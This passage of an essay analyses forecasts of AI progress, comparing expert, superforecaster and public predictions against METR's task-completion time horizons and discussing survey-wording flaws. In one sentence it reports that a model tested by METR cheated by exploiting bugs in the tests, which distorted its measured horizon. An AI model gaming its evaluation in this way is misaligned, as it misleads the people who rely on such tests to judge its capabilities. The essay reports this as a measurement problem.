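The question in the 2026 panel was much narrower and used the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve of this kind:

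$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *a* reflects how capable the system is, and *b* is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter *t* at which it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the system usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

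### What the panel's dates imply

The panel has three groups. The experts include AI scientists, economists, and people who work at AI companies or on policy. The superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and it is weighted to resemble the American population.

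When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{8}{1.5}\approx 2.4\ \text{doublings}$$

Dividing the time to each group's median date by 2.4 gives the rate of progress that the group was in effect predicting:

| Group | Median date for eight hours | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 2037 | 4.4 to 4.8 years |
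| Experts | 2030 | 1.5 to 1.9 years |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 8 to 13 months |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that AI's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that the 80% trend is very similar. At that rate, AI would reach a horizon of eight hours in about September 2027. All three groups therefore expected progress to slow down, the public by a factor of roughly eight.

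The public's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The panel's three groups gave similar median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon any model would have by the end of 2026, with 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Together, the public's medians imply that the horizon would double in the eight months to December, then take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight, only another 1.4 doublings. These medians come from two separate questions, and perhaps nobody held both views. But most people probably answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

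On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already longer than the public's forecast for the end of the year. If the horizon doubled every seven months from that level, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027.

The Mythos figure is no longer a good guide to what the best models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has few tasks that the newest models can't do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests so often that its estimated horizon depended heavily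 on how METR counted those runs.

### How far to trust the trend

The arithmetic assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the doublings in METR's seven-month average were therefore easier than the rest. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, however, difficulty rises with task length about as METR assumes, including between 1.5 and eight hours.

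Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or eight months at METR's rate, which could shift a forecast from 2027 to 2028 but not to 2037.

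A better defence of the public's date is that people may have been thinking about real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most work requires knowing the background and dealing with other people. METR says an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than to what an experienced employee could.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on the company's own research tasks that take people four to eight hours, AI agents working alone succeeded 13% of the time in March and 35% in October. The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

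In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. He compares these with estimates of METR's horizon based on other test scores, which are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. If those estimates are right, AI may already have reached or come close to eight hours on METR's scale in 2026, while remaining far below that in real work.

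Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, so someone who thought the question was about real work and answered 2037 was predicting one doubling roughly every two years. That forecast is slow but not absurd, since Naam also finds that the real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. But the panel's question was about METR's benchmark, for which 2037 already looks far too late.

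### When everyone reads the same scenarios

For Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts and the public read the same detailed descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. These are the average probabilities that each group gave:

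| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

The groups broadly agreed, and opinions varied much more within groups than between them. Among AI experts, for instance, the middle half gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. To the extent that the groups differed, the public expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, the reverse of the pattern for eight-hour tasks.

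Sharing the descriptions probably removed some disagreement about what terms like "AGI" mean. The 401 members of the public who finished the survey were also likely to be more interested in forecasting than most people, since the survey took participants across all the groups eight hours on average and members of the public received only $30 to $40 each.

Offering three scenarios may also have made the answers more alike. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see. With three scenarios, this moves answers towards a third for each, especially among people who know least. It would raise the probability the public gives to rapid progress even if people had no reason to expect it.

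The public's answers in Karger's study conflict sharply with those in the panel. On average, Karger's respondents gave a 59% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. In both scenarios, by 2030 AI can do most software jobs that take a person a week. The panel's public didn't expect AI to do eight-hour jobs until 2037. The two samples came from different places, and someone could choose the moderate scenario as the best overall match without believing every part of it. But the difference is so large that the wording of the question probably affects people's answers more than any settled opinion about the speed of AI does.

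### A badly worded question

The institute's panel had used a similar slow, moderate and rapid question in 2025, and critics found two faults in it. The report said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress. In fact, the survey had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030. The blogger titotal explained why the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but would wrongly report it 20% of the time when progress was slower. Then the chance that the panel says "rapid" is

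$$0.23\times0.9+0.77\times0.2\approx0.36$$

The question was even more complicated because it asked for a share of the panel rather than the chance of a majority. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and members of the public probably did too. The institute corrected the report's wording but defended its choice of question, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" in 2030 unless someone decides whether it happened. The critic accepted that point and suggested asking both questions.

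The other complaint, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), is that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. Anyone who expected slower progress had no suitable option, and readers may have taken the slow scenario as a sensible minimum.

Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so both complaints partly apply to their study. But it is easier to interpret because they asked for probabilities. Neither complaint applies to the panel's question about eight-hour tasks, because its answer is a number that anyone can check.

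### Forecasts and what happened

Experts have often been wrong about AI too, especially in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out in September 2026, less than a year later. If the 60% is spread evenly over the 15 years, the chance of success in the first year was

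$$1-0.4^{1/15}\approx 6\%$$

Most experts probably expected success later in the period, so their actual estimate for the first year was likely even lower.

One event with a 6% chance doesn't show that the experts' method was bad, but they had underestimated AI in mathematics before. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected machines to prove theorems worthy of a top journal around 2060.

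AI researchers expected machines to master some physical tasks too early. In Grace's 2016 survey, they predicted that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but when Grace asked again in 2023, researchers still put it in the future. Experts have also changed their forecasts considerably. Karger and colleagues cite Grace's later survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave 2047 as the date when machines would outperform people at all tasks, 14 years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

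The public's older forecasts are harder to check. We can't tell whether AGI arrived in 2025, as the AIMS respondents expected, because the survey didn't define it for them. Zhang and Dafoe's definition is clearer, and machines haven't met it in 2026 because they can't cook, clean, build or nurse better than the median person. The public gave only an even chance of meeting it by 2026, so the forecast wasn't badly wrong. It also looks better than it did in 2019, when most researchers thought many of the office tasks on which AI now matches people were decades away.

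### Why people might expect slow progress

Poor intuition about exponential growth is a plausible explanation for the public's forecast of 2037. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabino Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue it. After five more years, the index should reach about 22,000. In their experiments it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

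But this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose someone assumed that the 80% horizon would grow by the same number of hours every year. A year before the survey, it would have been about 27 minutes at METR's rate, so it had gained roughly an hour in that year. At that pace, gaining another 6.5 hours would take a little over six years, and AI would reach eight hours in 2032. The public's date is five years later, which implies slower than linear growth. The experts' date of 2030 falls between the linear and doubling projections.

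The bias might make people expect too little from a trend they can see, but not too much, so it also can't explain why Walsh's readers and Zhang and Dafoe's respondents expected faster progress than the experts did.

People may also expect slow progress because they think intelligence is unique to humans or living things. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. Surveys of how people see minds and surveys of when they expect AI to reach some level have mostly sampled different people. To test the idea well, researchers would need to ask the same people about human uniqueness, dualism or religion and about the dates they expect, then check whether the answers were still related after controlling for age, education and use of AI. Even then, they would show only a correlation.

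The existing figures give the idea little support. Americans who thought high-level machine intelligence impossible would have given it a near-zero chance even by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe's published distribution of answers shows that at most about one person in eight did so, fewer than the roughly one in five who tell pollsters that machines will never be more intelligent than people. It would also be surprising if belief in human uniqueness affected forecasts about software, because software is one of the areas where people rate AI most highly. That belief may matter more for therapy or judging, but the panel's question didn't cover those.

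Religion is an equally uncertain predictor of how people see AI. In the 2024 AIMS comparison, the Prolific sample was less religious than the usual sample and attributed less of a mind to AI, but the samples also differed in other ways. Exposure to machines may also affect religious belief. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in 2023 that religious belief had declined faster in places with more exposure to robots and AI.

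The best causal evidence concerns what people think a task requires. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a joke or a romantic partner. When the researchers described a task as more measurable and objective, people became more willing to rely on an algorithm for it. So changing how people see a task can change what they expect from machines now. Whether it would also change when they expect machines to master the task is unknown.

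News, personal use and distrust of companies could each affect the public's expectations, but the evidence for these is even weaker. Walsh's non-experts had just read an article about AI, which may have led them to give early dates, or the article may have attracted people who already expected a lot from AI. Americans who use AI often also rate it more highly, but using it may improve their opinion of it, or a high opinion may lead them to use it more. Distrust might lead people to dismiss a company's predictions as advertising, or to expect the company to race ahead regardless of the risks.

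When pollsters ask about the pace of AI, they usually ask whether it is too fast, and about half of the AIMS respondents said in 2023 that it was. But someone who gives that answer may have expected this speed and disliked it all along. Good polls on whether AI has moved faster than people expected are hard to find. Changes in people's forecasts are a better sign of surprise, because people who are surprised should revise their forecasts.

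In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, members of the institute's panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from the journalist Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The public's average rose least over those nine months of fast progress, although it started lowest and had the most room to rise. Answers to YouGov's questions about which jobs AI would do better in ten years also barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Perhaps the public wasn't surprised, or perhaps it hadn't followed the results that changed other people's minds. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a random half of a sample the record of METR's time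 horizons and then asking everyone to predict when AI will reach a given milestone.
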